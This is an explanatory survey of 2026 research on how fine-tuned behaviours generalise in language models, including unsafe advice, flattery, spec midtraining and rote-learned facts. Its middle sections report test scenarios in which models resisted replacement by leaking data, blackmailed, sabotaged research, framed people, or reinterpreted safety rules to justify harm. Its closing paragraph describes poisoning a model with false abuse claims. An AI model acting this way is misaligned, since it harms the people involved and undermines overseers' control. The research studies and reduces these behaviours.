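Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, asked whether the rate of a behaviour in the training subject predicts its rate elsewhere. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion weights to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user, varying the amount of data, the step size and other settings. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a line of the form

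Φ⁻¹(rate elsewhere) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28. The slope β describes how strongly the behaviour carries over. With invented values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.8, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 31% of the time. If its rate for medical advice were 90%, its rate for home repairs would be 70%.

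The same line roughly fitted all five models, with an R² of at least 0.9 for each of the 14 pairs of subjects in the main analysis. In a harder test, the researchers left a model out when fitting the line and then used the line to predict that model's results. The median R² was then 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. OLMo-3-7B was one exception, with a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66. All five were finished models, whereas Wen and colleagues found that the effect of insecure code varied between checkpoints of the same pre-training run.

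Stronger weight decay mostly moved a model along the same line, reducing the spread only by weakening what the model learned in the training subject. Training only the last three layers did change the slope. For unsafe advice, the slope was lower than when training the first three layers in all ten pairs of subjects, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models, so the behaviour spread less once a model had learned it well. Flattery spread almost completely whichever layers the researchers trained, and nobody knows why.

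These predictions estimate how much of a known behaviour will appear. Someone must first choose the behaviour, measure it in both subjects and fit the line. A line fitted to medical and home-repair advice would not have shown that fine-tuning on insecure code can lead a model to make suggestions about contract killers.

### Spreading good behaviour from narrow data

If fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can make a model broadly harmful, it might also make one broadly responsible. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral 7B that gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of harmful requests. They fine-tuned it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe responses to one kind of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. Another model had written the safe responses by following one of four ethical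 constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues or obedience to humans.

Even the least successful of these narrow models gave harmful responses about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test. It also improved on a category that the researchers had filtered out of the training data. A general habit of refusing could explain both results, so the researchers asked the models whether they agreed with statements about ethics. Models trained on the consequence-based responses agreed more with utilitarian statements and less with duty-based ones, and models trained on the duty-based responses did the opposite. A habit of refusing would not produce this difference. The other two constitutions provide weaker evidence, because the starting model already agreed with virtue ethics and the results for obedience were unclear.

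### Identical fine-tuning, different values

In May 2026, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a method for influencing which explanation a model adopts. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning in which the model trains on artificial documents about its model spec, a text describing how the developer wants the model to behave.

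They demonstrated the method with fine-tuning chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a general liking for American things, or only a taste in cheese. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

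The affordability model also favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Both results held across four training runs. Models trained on the documents with general chat data instead of the cheese chats showed these values less strongly, so the cheese chats contributed to the effect even though they never mentioned art or politics. However, the documents explicitly stated the connection between cheese and values, so the experiment shows that a model can use an explanation it is given, but not that it would have found one by itself.

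The researchers also tried the method on a safety problem in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking data. The fine-tuning data contained only simple conversations.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of harmful actions | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
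| Spec documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The documents added 41 million tokens of training, so the amount of training could explain part of the gain. To check this, Li and colleagues increased the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. The models that had trained on the documents did better at every data size, and matched the others with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data. The exception was Qwen3 with written reasoning, where both methods approached zero harmful actions at the largest data sizes, so the advantage may shrink when a developer has plenty of good examples. The cheese experiment is better evidence that content matters, because both models had a document stage and only the explanation differed.

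### Training on behaviour and training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report similar work on Claude in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 took harmful actions in 22% of runs, averaged over three invented situations that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI a name other than Claude. That fits the persona explanation, since safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character called Claude.

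The researchers fine-tuned the model on different kinds of examples. In some, an AI resisted temptations much like those in the test. In others, an AI advised a human user who faced an ethical dilemma.

| Fine-tuning examples | Amount | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 22% |
| AI resists temptation | about 30M tokens | 15% |
| AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | about 30M tokens | about 3% |
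| AI resists and discusses its ethical reasons | about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| AI advises a user in a dilemma | 3M tokens | about 1% |

A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 examples in each dataset gave similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference between 15% and 3%. More data did help once the examples included reasons. But the advice data did as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text, even though its situations were much less like the test.

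The examples with reasons may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues produced them by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be honest or to respect established rules, which they removed before training. For the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, harmful actions stayed at 19%. Rewriting can improve an answer's judgement, tone and caution as well as its reasons. A more precise test would keep the actions and replace the reasons with irrelevant ones of equal length.

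Variety had a separate but smaller effect. In a reinforcement-learning experiment, the researchers kept the users' requests the same but used more varied background instructions and added descriptions of tools the model didn't need. The model then improved somewhat faster on the temptation tests. No experiment varied the range of ethical dilemmas while holding the quality of the reasons fixed, so it is unknown how much variety contributed to the effect of the advice data.

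Training on situations close to the test also carried over poorly to different situations, as learning surface patterns does. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two are different production models, so other changes may have contributed. All the results come from the company that develops Claude, mostly from its own tests.

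### Rules and judgement

Anthropic claims that good values and judgement generalise better than rules imposed without explanation. On this view, a model that understands a rule's purpose can work out what to do in cases the rule does not mention. The opposing argument is that values are vague enough to justify almost anything under pressure, while detailed rules cover more situations and leave less to interpretation. Outsiders can also check more easily whether a model followed a rule than whether it judged well.

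Li and colleagues tested this with three specs built on the same five rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules of about the same total length as the explanations. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

Explanations and subrules both reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules, but with explanations the model less often reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. The corresponding figures for Qwen3-32B were 6%, 2% and 0%.

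These results support explaining rules, but they don't show that judgement can replace rules, because the spec with explanations also contained all five rules. The results also don't count against fixed rules in general, since adding more rules helped too.

### Generalising from facts learned by rote

Training on reasons gives a model the explanation before or along with the examples. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) reversed this order in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, an ICLR paper. They had a model memorise facts in a meaningless form, then explained the form to it.

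The researchers invented 100 pairs of names for each of five relations, such as a person and their mother. In the rote stage, Qwen2.5-1.5B was given "Gene Finley" followed by a meaningless marker and learned to continue with "Cody Ross". All pairs with the same relation shared a marker. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", for some of the pairs. They tested it on the remaining pairs, on new phrasings, and in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

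After the rote stage, the model answered 36% of the test questions correctly. One pass through 50 facts per relation, all in a single phrasing, raised this to 76%, and using ten phrasings raised it to 91%. The model also did well in the four other languages, although every fine-tuning question was in English. It still did badly on questions about unrelated relations, so it was not giving the associated name whenever it saw a familiar one.

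More thorough memorising led to better generalisation. The table shows results for the relation between authors and their works, after fine-tuning on 50 facts with one phrasing.

| Passes in the rote stage | Recall with the marker | Accuracy on new phrasings after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 35% |
| 6 | 100% | 89% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 100% | 98% |

Fine-tuning on a single fact, repeated eight times, was enough for about 75% accuracy on new phrasings.

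By the counterfactual definition, the model had still memorised every fact. If the researchers had left Angela Becker and her mother out of the rote stage, no number of questions about other families would have taught the model the name. Only the meaning of the marker generalised. All 100 facts depended on the marker, so connecting it to one question made the other facts available too, much as strengthening one character changes answers on many subjects. Models that had memorised the pairs without a marker could not generalise in this way.

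The model remained weak at reasoning with the memorised facts. Training on some reversed questions, which ask for the child instead of the mother, raised accuracy on the other pairs from 0% to only 26%. The model answered all of these questions correctly when the facts were in its prompt. Accuracy on questions that combine two facts was 14% without the rote stage and stayed there after 5, 10 or 15 passes. It rose to 36% after 20 passes, so this gain appeared in only one setting.

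The shared marker also makes stored facts easy to misuse. After a model had memorised 100 mother-child pairs, the researchers fine-tuned it on false statements that the mothers in 50 of the pairs were abusing their children. The model generalised the claim to the other 50 pairs and still answered correctly when asked who a person's mother was.
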